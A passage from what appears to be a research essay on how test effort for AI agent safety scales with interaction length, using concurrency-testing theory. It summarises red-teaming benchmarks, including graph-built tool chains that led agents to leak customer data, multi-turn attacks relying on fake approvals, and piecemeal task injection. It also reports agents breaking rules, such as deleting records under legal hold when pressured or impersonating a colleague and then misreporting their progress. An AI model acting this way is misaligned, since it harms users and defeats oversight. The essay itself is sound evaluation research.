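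*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for failures in a much larger system, a simulated set of 30 services with 914 tools. The method builds a graph that links two tools when using one can supply something the other needs. It then works backwards from a tool that could do harm to find a chain of steps leading to it, and writes a harmless-looking user request around that chain. In one case, a user asked for help with a disputed subscription. The agent collected the customer's details from several services and posted them to a chat channel that an outside debt-collection company could read.

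Of the 250 scenarios per model, between 7.6% (Claude Opus 4.8) and 31.6% (GLM-5.2) ended in harm. An older method, in which a language model proposes the chains, averaged 10.5%, compared with 19.2% for the graph. Jung and colleagues counted a failure only if two language-model judges both confirmed it. Accepting either judge's verdict would have raised the rates by 15 to 30 percentage points.

The runs used five services on average, and the harmful chains typically had eight or nine planned steps. Neither number is an interaction strength. In the subscription case, the failure might need only two conditions: private details in the agent's context and a channel with outsiders in it. Jung and colleagues could often replace steps that were not central to the harm and still get a harmful result. Longer chains also did not consistently produce more harm, perhaps because they gave the agent more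 chances to notice a problem.

Nobody appears to have measured the distribution of interaction strengths in agent failures. The interaction rule may hold for agents, and the group-chat fault in OpenClaw is the kind of simple failure it predicts. But there is no set of agent failure records comparable to the medical recalls or the NASA error reports to check the rule against.

Such a study looks feasible. Researchers could take known failures, remove one condition at a time, and repeat each reduced run to see whether the failure persists. X-AgentRed produced 192 confirmed failures with about nine steps in each. Repeating every removal ten times would take roughly 17,000 runs, about a third of what Ma and colleagues used for a single evaluation. Removing one step at a time would miss cases where either of two steps is enough, so the study would give only a lower limit on the number of conditions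 each failure needs. That would still help a tester of the office assistant decide whether to plan for hundreds of tests or tens of thousands.

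## How does the difficulty grow with the length of the interaction?

Each extra step multiplies the number of possible histories, just as an extra channel does. Unlike channels, steps come in an order, so what an agent reads at step 3 can change what it does at step 9, but not the reverse. A failure may therefore depend on when things happen as well as on what the agent reads. The number of tests needed to find the failure may grow exponentially with the length of the run, grow slowly, or even shrink, depending on how much of the order matters.

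### The combination lock

The worst case resembles a combination lock. One exact sequence of *T* choices, each from *m* options, triggers the failure. All other sequences look the same to the tester, who can only try the *m*ᵀ possible sequences one after another. A lock with six dials of ten digits each has a million combinations, and a tester who never repeats one needs about half a million tries on average.

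If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the tester can set the dials one at a time, with at most ten tries for each, so *mT* = 60 tries are always enough. If the lock clicks only when two neighboring dials are both right, the tester has to search three pairs with 100 combinations each, which takes at most 300 tries. With a click for every three dials, the maximum is 2,000. In general, a signal after every *s* correct choices reduces the maximum to (*T*/*s*)*m*ˢ, which grows exponentially only with the length of the longest stretch without a signal.

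Agents are harder to search than locks because a lock's dials stay where the tester leaves them. Unless the tester can save and restore the agent's state, trying a new input at step 6 means rerunning the first five steps. The 60 tries then take 10 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 210 steps, and the agent may behave differently when steps are rerun.

### Failures that depend on a few orderings

Software engineers face this problem in concurrent programs, where several sequences of instructions, called threads, run at the same time and share memory. A schedule is the order in which the threads' instructions run. Bindal, Bansal and Lal (2012), in *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs*, calculate that two threads of 100 instructions each have about 10⁵⁹ schedules. An agent's environment is similar because its user, correspondents and some of its tools act at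 their own pace while it works.

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) considers a program whose *n* threads execute *k* steps in total. Such a program has roughly *n*ᵏ schedules. If an adversary could make exactly one of them fail, no random method would find it with a probability above 1/*n*ᵏ, as with the combination lock. But real concurrency bugs usually depend only on the order of a few instructions in a few threads. A bug's depth, *d*, is the smallest number of ordering constraints sufficient to expose it.

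Suppose the office assistant pays an invoice before reading the email that cancels it. This failure requires only one ordering constraint, payment before reading, so its depth is 1. If the assistant checks who is in a chat channel, an outsider joins, and the assistant then posts confidential figures, the depth is 2. The check must come before the outsider joins, and the outsider must join before the post. Conditions in the program can add further constraints, such as when a program reaches a faulty instruction only after another thread has set a flag.

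A scheduler that flips a coin at every step does badly even at depth 1. If a bug appears only when one thread of 100 instructions finishes before another starts, the coin has to favor the same thread 100 times in a row, which has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Burckhardt and colleagues' scheduler makes far fewer random choices:

1. Before the run, it gives the *n* threads random priorities and picks *d* − 1 of the *k* steps at random as change points.
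2. During the run, it always executes the highest-priority thread that is not waiting for something.
3. At each change point, it lowers the current thread's priority below all the initial ones.

In the coin-flip example, whichever thread has the higher priority runs to the end, so this scheduler exposes the bug in half of all runs.

The general guarantee has a short explanation. A bug's first constraint requires one thread to hold back until another has acted. This is certain to happen if the thread that must wait has the lowest initial priority, which has probability 1/*n*. Each of the other *d* − 1 constraints needs a thread to pause at a particular step, and a random change point falls on that step with probability 1/*k*. Since the choices are independent, one run exposes the bug with probability at least

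1/(*n* *k*ᵈ⁻¹).

The full proof imagines a second scheduler that knows the constraints, and establishes that the random one produces the same schedule at least this often. For five threads, the guarantee gives:

| Bug depth | Probability per run, 100 steps | Runs for a 95% chance | Probability per run, 200 steps | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 14 | 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
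| 3 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |

Doubling the length of the run raises the number of schedules from about 10⁷⁰ to 10¹⁴⁰, but at depth 1 the length doesn't affect the number of runs needed. At greater depths, the number of runs needed grows as a power of the length, with an exponent that depends on the depth.

### What the scheduler found

Burckhardt and colleagues ran programs with known bugs a million times each, both with their scheduler and under stress testing, the usual method of running a program repeatedly under heavy load. Four of the six programs show the range of results:

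| Program | Bug depth | Stress testing | Randomized scheduler | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes (scientific benchmark) | 1 | 0.7% | 49% | 50% |
| PBZIP2 (file compression) | 2 | 0% | 70% | 0.01% |
| Work-stealing queue | 2 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Dryad (distributed computing) | 2 | 0% | 16% | 0.002% |

Barnes fell slightly short of the guarantee because the researchers had adjusted the scheduler to stop one thread from blocking the others forever. With the depth set to 1, the scheduler also exposed previously unknown bugs in Internet Explorer and Mozilla Firefox. The Firefox test executed 38 million operations at which threads could affect one another, so the length of a run is no obstacle when a single ordering is enough to trigger the bug.

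Stress testing failed because repetition alone produced little variety. In the work-stealing queue, the researchers tracked 168 ordered pairs of events. Stress testing covered at most 20% of them and no new ones after 8,192 runs, whereas the randomized scheduler eventually covered them all. Testers of agents could make the same mistake if they repeat a task with every tool responding instantly and every email arriving before the run starts.

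The guaranteed minimum is often far below the actual probability because it covers the worst case, in which each pause must fall on one exact step. In practice, a pause anywhere within a range of steps may be enough, or the same faulty code may run many times. When Burckhardt and colleagues increased the number of items in the work-stealing queue from 4 to 64, the guarantee fell but the measured probability stayed the same. When they added threads, the measured probability rose.

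Bindal and colleagues object that *n* *k*ᵈ⁻¹ may still be too many schedules for most programs. They propose examining interactions through only one or two shared variables at a time, and cite an earlier study in which 66% of non-deadlock concurrency bugs involved a single variable. For an agent, this might mean varying the timing of events that affect one file or one stored memory. Burckhardt and colleagues also reduced *k* by placing change points only where threads communicate. An agent that takes hundreds of steps may have only a few dozen where outside events could matter.

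The tester still has to find the right content. Burckhardt and colleagues assume that the tester already has inputs that can trigger the bug, and call finding them a challenging open problem. Their guarantee also depends on the program responding the same way whenever the input and schedule are the same. If an agent fails in only one of ten runs with the right schedule, the tester needs about ten times as many runs.

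### Events that create other events

A tester of agents rarely knows in advance which events a run will contain, because one tool result leads the agent to make another call. *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* addresses a similar problem in groups of computers that exchange messages. Its version of the scheduler sorts events into chains as they appear and gives the chains random priorities. For *k* events, it exposes a bug of depth *d* with probability at least 1/(*w*² *k*ᵈ⁻¹), where *w* is the largest number of events that do not depend on each other. Not knowing the events in advance therefore replaces the factor *n* with *w*², but the difficulty grows with length in the same way.

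They tested it on Cassandra, a distributed database with a known bug that takes several reorderings to trigger. Choosing randomly among the available events never exposed the bug in 1,000 runs. The new scheduler found it once in 1,000 runs at depth 5, once at depth 6 and never at depth 4. One success against none is no evidence that the new scheduler works better. But with 54 events and a width of about ten, its guaranteed minimum chance of finding the bug at depth 5 is around one in 850 million per run, so even a single success in 1,000 runs suggests that many different orders expose the bug.

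The results for ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of computers, are stronger. Kulahcioglu Ozkan and colleagues looked for elections in which the computers disagreed about who the leader was. Random choice produced 12 in 1,000 runs, and the scheduler produced 26 to 42, depending on its settings. Assuming a greater depth did not consistently help. They acknowledge that their method does not always beat random choice.

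### How many orders must a tester try?

A tester who wants certainty instead of a probability needs a set of schedules that contains every relevant order at least once. Chistikov, Majumdar and Niksic (2016), in *Hitting Families of Schedules for Asynchronous Programs*, call this a *d*-hitting family: for any *d* events and any order in which they can occur, at least one schedule runs them in that order. Their *d* counts events, whereas bug depth counts constraints, so *t* will stand for the number of events here. (The chat-channel failure has two constraints but three events.)

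How fast the family has to grow with the total number of events, *N*, depends on how the events constrain each other:

| Dependencies between events | Orders of 2 events | Orders of 3 events | Orders of *t* > 3 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 schedules | grows as log *N* | grows as log *N* |
| Balanced tree, where each event enables others | 2 schedules | grows as log *N* | at most (log *N*)ᵗ⁻¹, times a constant |
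| A fixed chain and one free event | 2 schedules | *N* schedules | *N* schedules |

The last row is the most relevant to a single agent, whose own steps form a chain. The free event might be an outsider joining the channel. If the failure depends only on whether the outsider joins before or after some step, two tests are enough, one with the outsider present from the start and one where the outsider joins at the end. If the outsider must join between two consecutive steps for the failure to occur, and the tester doesn't know which two, the tester has to try every gap. A run of 20 steps then needs 21 tests, and a run of 40 steps needs 41.

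Events without dependencies are much cheaper to cover. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*, introduced the sequence covering array, a set of tests that contains every order of every *t* events, with other events allowed in between. For two events the tester needs only some order and its reverse. Larger arrays also stay small:

| Events | Possible orders | Tests for every order of 3 | Tests for every order of 4 |
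|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 14 | 72 |
| 20 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 22 | 134 |
| 40 | 8 × 10⁴⁷ | 32 | 198 |
| 80 | 7 × 10¹¹⁸ | 42 | 264 |

The explanation is the same as for ordinary covering arrays. A random order of all the events contains a given order of *t* events with probability 1/*t*!, however many other events there are. *Sequence Covering Arrays* (Chee, Colbourn and colleagues, 2013) uses this to show that the number of tests needed grows at most logarithmically with the number of events, and also gives a logarithmic lower limit. The number of tests grows much faster with *t*, because any array needs at least *t*! tests, which is six for three events and 720 for six.

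Kuhn and colleagues developed the method for a mission-critical system in which people had to connect five peripherals to a laptop by hand. Its eight steps could be done in about 7,000 valid, distinct orders. They started from a 12-test array, and the tests found several errors that no ordering of just two events could explain. But the testers had to rearrange half of the original tests, which were impossible to run because they started a scan before opening the application that performs it. An agent's tasks have many more such dependencies.

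A little evidence suggests that *t* is usually small. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* notes that in failure reports involving sequences, the failure generally depended on whether one event had happened at some point before another. Ratliff's undergraduate thesis, *Black-Box Testing Mobile Applications Using Sequence Covering Arrays* (2018), examined 592 reports of security flaws in the Android operating system and attributed 49 to events or sequences of events. Most of the 49 needed only one event, and progressively fewer needed more. Ratliff had expected the opposite, reasoning that ordinary testing would already have caught the simple ones.

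These 49 flaws are not very representative of what can go wrong in an agent. Ratliff excluded flaws that depended on particular data as well as on events, and most language model failures presumably depend on what the model reads.

### Content and position together

A tester can cover both content and order by treating each position in a sequence as a separate factor. *GUI Interaction Testing*, by Yuan, Cohen and Memon, does this for programs with graphical interfaces. Three possible actions at each of four positions give 81 sequences, and nine tests cover every pair of actions at every pair of positions. The same array covers the office assistant's four channels at one step.

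A crash in FreeMind, a diagramming program, illustrates the need for longer sequences. The program crashed when a user had marked an item in a certain way, added a new item below it, and then added one above it. The user could do the first two actions in either order, but the third had to come last, and using "undo" just before the third action prevented the crash. Testing only pairs of actions would have missed it. On eight applications, Yuan and colleagues' longer tests detected many faults that exhaustive sets of short tests had missed.

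Counted this way, a 20-step run of the office assistant has 80 factors, as before, and a 40-step run has 160, so doubling the steps requires the same number of tests as doubling the channels. The table adds runs of 200 steps and the total number of steps that the tests take:

| Steps per run | Possible histories | Tests for all pairs | Tests for all triples | Tests for all six-way combinations | Total steps for all triples |
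|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10³⁸ | 88 | 388 | 19,024 | 7,760 |
| 40 | 10⁷⁶ | 99 | 443 | 22,124 | 17,720 |
| 200 | 10³⁸² | 127 | 572 | 29,214 | 114,400 |

A run ten times as long needs only about 50% more tests. But each test is also ten times as long, so the total number of steps grows slightly faster than the length of the run. That increase is still small compared with the growth in the number of possible histories.

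It is also optimistic, because the agent's actions determine which inputs it reads. A test may place a forbidden instruction on a web page at step 9, but if the assistant is reading email at that step, the instruction has no effect. Suppose the assistant reads one of its four channels at each step, chosen at random. It then reads all three inputs of a particular triple, each at a different step, in an average of one test out of 4³ = 64. The formula then gives about 25,000 tests to cover all such triples, instead of 388. For six-way combinations, the number rises from 19,000 to about 76 million.

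The tester can recover some of this loss by defining factors relative to what the agent does, such as "the third email it opens" instead of "the email at step 9". Ratliff used a similar method for events that become available only after others, inserting any missing prerequisite before the event. This made the test longer but kept it valid. Neither method makes an agent visit a channel that it has no reason to use.

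Each test also needs repeats and varied wordings, just as it did for channels.

When an agent keeps its memory between tasks, a combination of inputs may be harmful only after a different combination in an earlier task. In *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems*, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker study programs whose response depends on their current state. In their example, an error appears only when a program writes to a file that an earlier operation has filled. Six tests that cover every pair of settings miss the error in one order, but swapping the third and fourth tests exposes it.

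They prove that, to cover every series of *s* combinations in every order, a tester needs to run *s* covering arrays one after another. If the tester runs the office assistant's nine one-step tests twice in a row without clearing its memory, the 18 tests include every pair of channel contents followed by every other pair. Three stages take 27 tests. The number of tests is therefore proportional to the number of stages that must occur in order, provided that the state left by earlier tests persists.

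### When longer runs find more

A longer run also gives the agent more opportunities to fail. In the simplest model, the hazard is a constant *q*, so every step has the same probability of failure whatever came before. A run of *T* steps then fails with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵀ.

If *q*, the chance of failure at each step, is one in 1,000, a 20-step run fails 2.0% of the time and a 200-step run 18.1% of the time. The longer run is about nine times as likely to fail, but it also uses more steps, and the average number of steps needed to see a failure is the same for both. When each run stops at the first failure or after *T* steps, its average length is [1 − (1 − *q*)ᵀ]/*q*, and the tester needs 1/[1 − (1 − *q*)ᵀ] runs on average to see a failure. Multiplying the two gives 1/*q* steps, regardless of *T*.

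In this example, the tester needs on average either 50.5 runs of 19.8 steps or 5.5 runs of 181 steps. Both come to 1,000 steps. With a constant hazard, step 150 of an old run is no more likely to fail than step 1 of a new one, so it makes no difference where the tester cuts. (The costs may still differ. Starting a run takes some effort, while late steps can be expensive because the model has a longer record to process.)

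Cutting matters once the hazard changes during the run. The next table compares three invented agents by the average number of steps it takes to find one failure:

| Hazard per step | 5-step runs | 20-step runs | 50-step runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.5% | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Zero for ten steps, then 1% | never | 205 | 130 |
| 1% for five steps, then 0.1% | 100 | 302 | 515 |

Running another step is worthwhile if that step's hazard is higher than the average number of failures per step in runs of the current length. Otherwise, the tester would do better to start a new run.

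A rising hazard is likely when a failure needs accumulated state, such as instructions stored in memory or a long record that pushes earlier rules out of view. Suppose three events must happen in order, each has a 1% chance of occurring at any step once the previous one has happened, and restarting erases all progress. Only one in 1,000 runs of 20 steps gets through all three events, so the tester needs about 20,000 steps to see the failure. A single uninterrupted run takes 300 steps on average. Short runs are inefficient here because about 82% of them end before the first event, and the rest usually lose their progress when the tester restarts.

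This failure involves several ordered events, as the deeper concurrency bugs do, but a longer run makes it easier to find because its events can happen at any step. Burckhardt and colleagues' guarantee also accounts for bugs that need a pause at one exact step. Extra steps make a failure easier to find when they give the right events more chances to occur, but harder when they only add places to look.

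The average hazard across many runs can fall even when no run becomes safer, because tasks differ. If half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 2% per step and the other half never fail, the average hazard starts at 1%. After 50 steps, most runs on the fragile tasks have failed, and the average among the surviving runs is about 0.5%. The tester should still cut runs early in this case, since a new task is more likely to be fragile than one whose run has survived that long.

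To check whether length matters for a particular agent, a tester could compare short and long runs with the same total number of steps, say 500 runs of 20 steps and 50 runs of 200, drawing both from the same mix of tasks. If the hazard is constant, both groups should have about the same number of failures. At a hazard of one in 1,000 per step, that is roughly ten failures per group, so chance alone could easily produce a split of 12 to 8. Only a difference as large as 15 to 5 would be reasonably good evidence that run length had an effect.

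## Do longer tests of AI agents find more failures?

In 2026, several research groups varied the maximum number of turns in tests of AI agents. They found more failures in longer tests, although each additional turn usually added fewer than the one before. All of these tests were much shorter than the runs agents now do in ordinary use.

### Thirteen models at four lengths

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. It uses 35 scenarios in areas such as finance, customer service and software operations, each with working tools, rules about what the agent may do, and an environment that the agent's actions change. A language model plays the user. In an attack run, the model pursues a forbidden goal using one of 22 families of attack, such as relying on an expired approval, and reads the agent's last reply before writing each message. A run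 counts as an unsafe completion if the agent performs or enables the prohibited action.

Asif and colleagues tested the same combinations of scenario and attack with limits of one, four and eight turns, and at full length. Their runs averaged 14.7 turns. The table gives unsafe completions for six of the 13 models. The last three columns, which are not in their paper, show the average hazard per turn, calculated from the published percentages by taking 14.7 turns as full length.

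| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length | Hazard, turns 2–4 | Hazard, turns 5–8 | Hazard after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1% | 3% | 5% | 8% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
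| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

For GPT-4o, 95% of runs survived one turn and 89% survived four. If turns two to four all had the same hazard *h*, then 0.95 × (1 − *h*)³ = 0.89, which gives *h* ≈ 2.2%. Full-length tests of GPT-4o exposed more than four times as many failures as one-turn tests, but a turn near the end exposed only about a fifth as many as the first. The exact length of the runs doesn't matter much. The hazard at the last turn would be 1.5% if full length were 12 turns and 0.6% if it were 19.

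The decline is clear only for the weaker models. Claude Opus 4.6 has roughly the same hazard throughout, and a one-turn test would have found none of its failures. But the published figures are whole percentages. If the benchmark's roughly 2,500 runs were spread evenly over the models, each model would have about 190, and one percentage point would equal about two runs. The figures would therefore not show a small rise or fall in the safest models' hazard.

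Part of the gain from longer tests comes from refusals that did not last. Of the attack runs in which GPT-4o first refused the critical request, 27% still ended in an unsafe completion, compared with 60% for Mistral Large 3 and 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester who stopped at the first refusal would have counted all of these runs as safe. (The figures for the strongest models do not quite fit together. According to Asif and colleagues, 4% of attack runs against GPT-5.6 Sol became unsafe after a refusal, yet only 2% became unsafe at all. Perhaps the two numbers come from different batches of runs.)

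### A falling hazard without safer agents

It would be natural to read the GPT-4o row as evidence that the model grows more careful as a conversation goes on. But the average hazard also falls when fragile cases fail early and drop out, as in the earlier example of fragile and safe tasks, and a mixture of this kind would produce the same numbers. Suppose that out of every 1,000 cases:

- 50 fail on the first turn;
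- 225 have a 10% chance of failing on every later turn;
- 725 never fail.

The failure rates at one, four, eight and 14.7 turns are then 5%, 11%, 17% and 22%, which match the published row. By the end, about 172 of the 225 fragile cases have failed.

The match is weak evidence that cases divide this way, since the mixture has three adjustable numbers and the row has only four. An agent that becomes warier after a few suspicious requests could produce the same curve. Repeating every case many times would help separate the two explanations, because failures would keep coming from the same fragile cases if there were a mixture, but would be spread evenly if all cases were alike and the agent became warier.

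### Sixteen failures, none of them early

Asif and colleagues also plotted when the failure occurred in 16 unsafe runs. None failed in the first four turns. Three had failed by turn 5, eight by turn 11, 13 by turn 13, and all of them by turn 19. Their table looks very different. In its GPT-4o row, tests limited to four turns produced half as many failures as full-length tests.

Sixteen runs is a small sample of the more than 500 unsafe ones, and Asif and colleagues do not say which models produced them. But if half of all failures happened in the first four turns, a random sample of 16 would miss them all only once in about 65,000 tries. If a quarter did, it would miss them all only 1% of the time. Unless the researchers picked out late failures to plot, something other than chance probably explains the difference.

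The most likely reason is that the simulated attacker behaves differently in a four-turn test than in the first four turns of a longer one, because it is given the turn limit. It begins with legitimate requests, adds pressure such as a deadline or a claimed approval, then makes the forbidden request and rephrases it if the agent refuses. With 15 turns, it can spend the first four on harmless requests that give the agent little opportunity to fail, whereas with one turn it presumably has to make the forbidden request immediately.

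If so, the table measures how much an attacker gains from being allowed a longer plan, and the traces record when a long plan reaches its critical request. The per-turn figures above are then not strictly hazards, because each column comes from a differently paced attack. A tester who stopped 15-turn attacks on GPT-4o after four turns to save money would therefore probably find far fewer failures than the 11% in the table.

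Measuring the hazard properly requires a single set of full-length runs, with a record of the turn at which each failure happened and how many runs were still going at that point. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a 2026 survey of agent safety, similarly recommends testing agents on increasingly long runs and reporting how many steps they take before their first violation.

### More turns or better messages?

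Jiang and colleagues compared adding turns with another way of using testing effort. Their benchmark, AgentLAB, contains 644 attack cases in 28 environments and caps each attack at five to 20 turns, depending on its type. They varied the cap for two of the five attack types, testing GPT-4o and Qwen-3. In one type, a malicious user talks the agent into a harmful task. In the other, task injection, an outsider plants the harmful task piece by piece in content the agent reads.

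Both types of attack succeeded more often as the number of turns increased. The success rate of task injection against GPT-4o rose from zero with no attack turns to about 80% with five. Against Qwen-3, it levelled off at around 90% after three.

Jiang and colleagues then varied the number of optimization steps, in which the attacking model revises a message using feedback on the attack's progress. Adding steps also helped the attack, but more gradually, and the researchers conclude that the number of turns matters more. That is plausible, but they compared one turn with one optimization step, and the two may require different numbers of model calls. Task injection also needs several turns to deliver its installments, so a low turn limit puts it at a disadvantage. A conventional injection, delivered in one message, succeeded against GPT-4o in 62.5% of cases, so length alone cannot explain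 most of the rise from zero to 80%.

The results also show that a hazard measured with one set of attacks is a poor guide to the hazard with another. If the hazard were constant, task injection's 79.9% success in five turns would mean that GPT-4o failed 27% of the time per turn. The same calculation for BLINDSPOT, with 22% in 14.7 turns, gives 1.7%. Both figures are for the same model, but the tasks and the attacks differ. Extra turns made no difference against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, where task injection never succeeded, either in one message or in several.

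### The same scenarios at four and ten turns

In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller but better-controlled comparison. Their main test put 12 models through 1,072 automatically generated scenarios, with a limit of four turns. To check whether this limit hid later failures, they ran 180 scenarios twice, once with a four-turn limit and once with a ten-turn limit. Both runs of each scenario used the same model, attacker settings and judge.

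The hazards in the table are again derived from the published percentages.

| Type of failure | Scenarios | Unsafe, 4-turn limit | Unsafe, 10-turn limit | Hazard, turns 1–4 | Hazard, turns 5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated errors | 35 | 62.9% | 80.0% | 22% | 10% |
| Drift from the original objective | 35 | 62.9% | 62.9% | 22% | 0% |
| The other 14 types | 110 | 30.9% | 35.5% | 9% | 1% |
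| All | 180 | 43.3% | 49.4% | 13% | 2% |

The rise was largest for accumulated errors, where small mistakes build up over several steps and the agent skips the check that would have caught them. This makes sense because such failures need time to develop, yet their hazard also seems to have fallen by half. Objective drift sounds just as gradual but did not increase. Perhaps agents that will swap one goal for another under pressure usually do so within four turns.

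These differences rest on few cases. The increase in accumulated errors comes from six scenarios that all changed from safe to unsafe. (The exact test gives the paper's *p*-value of 0.031 for six changes in the same direction.) For the full set, the *p*-value of 0.035 implies that 17 scenarios changed from safe to unsafe and six changed from unsafe to safe. A higher limit cannot undo a failure, so the six changes to safe probably reflect chance differences between two runs of the same scenario, or inconsistent judging. When Jia and colleagues asked people to label 160 runs from the main test, individual labels agreed with the automatic judge 78% of the time. If the judge sometimes labels safe runs as unsafe, it might also do so more often when it has ten turns to read instead of four.

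Jia and colleagues also examined 170 failures and found that in 93 of them (55%), the first unsafe behavior came in the first two turns. They take this to suggest that many failures emerge before any extended interaction. But the tests had a limit of four turns. If an agent had a 13% chance of failing on each turn, given that it hadn't failed already, 57% of failures would come in the first two turns, so the figure is no evidence that early turns are especially dangerous. It does contrast with BLINDSPOT's traces, probably because the simulated user in ForesightSafety-SAGE applies pressure from the first message, whereas many of BLINDSPOT's attackers begin with harmless requests.

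### From 15 turns to hundreds of steps

None of these tests allowed an attack many more than 20 turns. The tests are similarly short when measured in steps, since runs in BLINDSPOT averaged between 4.5 and 23 tool calls, depending on the attack family.

Agents already work for far longer than this. In the ordinary software and research tasks studied in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), runs averaged between 10 and 33 steps but could reach 200. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at 44.5% of the harder tasks within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200. The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark whose runs average more than 400 tool calls. All of these measure whether agents can complete tasks, not whether they break rules along the way. Deployed runs are also getting longer.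 *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic data in which the longest turns nearly doubled in length in three months.

The short tests are almost no help in predicting failure rates at such lengths. If GPT-4o's hazard (its chance of failing on a given turn if it has not failed before) stayed at the last measured value of 0.9%, 86% of BLINDSPOT's attack runs would end in failure within 200 turns. A model that assumes a mixture of easy and hard cases fits the same data, but under that model the failure rate could never exceed 27.5%.

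Even if an agent's hazard were certain to keep falling, that would not settle whether the agent eventually fails. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent with repeated opportunities to break a rule will eventually break it, with probability 1, if its hazard at each opportunity stays above some minimum and these minimums add up to infinity. The minimums can meet this condition even if they shrink towards zero. If the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of having no failure after *n* opportunities is 1/(*n* + 1), which approaches zero. But if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent has a 50% chance of never failing. A dozen noisy data points from a test might not be enough to distinguish these two steadily falling sequences.

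The theorem counts opportunities to fail rather than turns, which is sensible. An agent that spends 100 turns discussing a report and then deletes one file has had one chance to delete the wrong file. Adding harmless turns to a test does not add opportunities to fail, though it may raise the chance of failure at the next one.

### Failures without an attacker

Shen and colleagues tested whether longer interactions reveal more failures. In each of 103 scenarios, a user gives an agent a task and a rule, such as asking for approval before deleting any email. After some unrelated and harmless conversation, the user asks the agent to resume the task, with or without repeating the rule. Either way, the rule still applies and remains in the conversation history. The long histories contain 56 to 160 turns, which makes this one of the few safety tests longer than 20 turns. The table shows the share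 of runs in which the agent completed the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

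GPT-5.5's failure rate rose twelvefold when the history was long and the user did not repeat the rule. Neither condition alone made a difference. In combinatorial testing terms, this failure requires two conditions, so a tester who lengthened the conversations but restated the rules each time would have missed it.

Each history has many turns but only about 6,000 tokens, or roughly 40 to 110 per turn, and the agent receives it ready-made instead of producing it by working. By comparison, *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes robot tasks of hundreds of steps, in which tens of thousands of tokens accumulate between the instruction to avoid an obstacle and the moment the arm approaches it. The experiment also compares only two lengths, so it cannot show whether the failure rate rises gradually or jumps at some point.

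In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced where ordinary failures began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs from their main source, the original error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible result was 67% of the run. They also cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs that found the same pattern of early errors and late symptoms.

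In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run was long, but only two of its actions changed anything outside the agent, and both came before the wait.

A short run may therefore already contain the error that will cause a failure, even though a judge who looks only at the outcome would see nothing wrong. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the end. Testers might therefore find some late failures by checking intermediate steps, without running every test to completion.

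The study is a limited guide to hazards. Wang and colleagues examined only failed runs, so they cannot say how likely an agent is to go wrong at each step. Symptoms appear late partly because the researchers counted a failure as visible only when the system gave its final answer or the run ended. A language model did the annotation, and no person has yet checked a sample of it. Most of the failures were wrong or missing answers rather than broken rules, and in 92 of the 95 runs the agents never touched a shared or outside system.

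Longer runs may be most dangerous when the agent ought to stop. Lee, Hwang and colleagues gave four models tasks that required breaking a documented rule, such as freeing storage space when the only records left to delete were under a legal hold. Telling the agents to finish the job, and urging them on up to six times when they tried to stop, raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%. The experiment does not separate the effect of the extra steps from that of the pressure to continue, but a test that ends when the agent first tries to stop would miss many of these violations.

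## Do multi-turn attacks beat the same number of fresh attempts?

An attacker who talks to a model for ten turns gets ten replies, any of which might break the rules. Many studies compare such a conversation with a single prompt, which gets only one reply. A fairer comparison is with ten prompts, each sent in a new conversation.

A multi-turn attack has three possible advantages over a single prompt. The attacker gets more attempts, can read each reply before writing the next message, and can build up context. The model's input includes the earlier exchanges, along with its own answers, so it may treat a harmful request as the natural next step. An attacker who starts a new conversation for each attempt keeps the first two advantages but loses the accumulated context.

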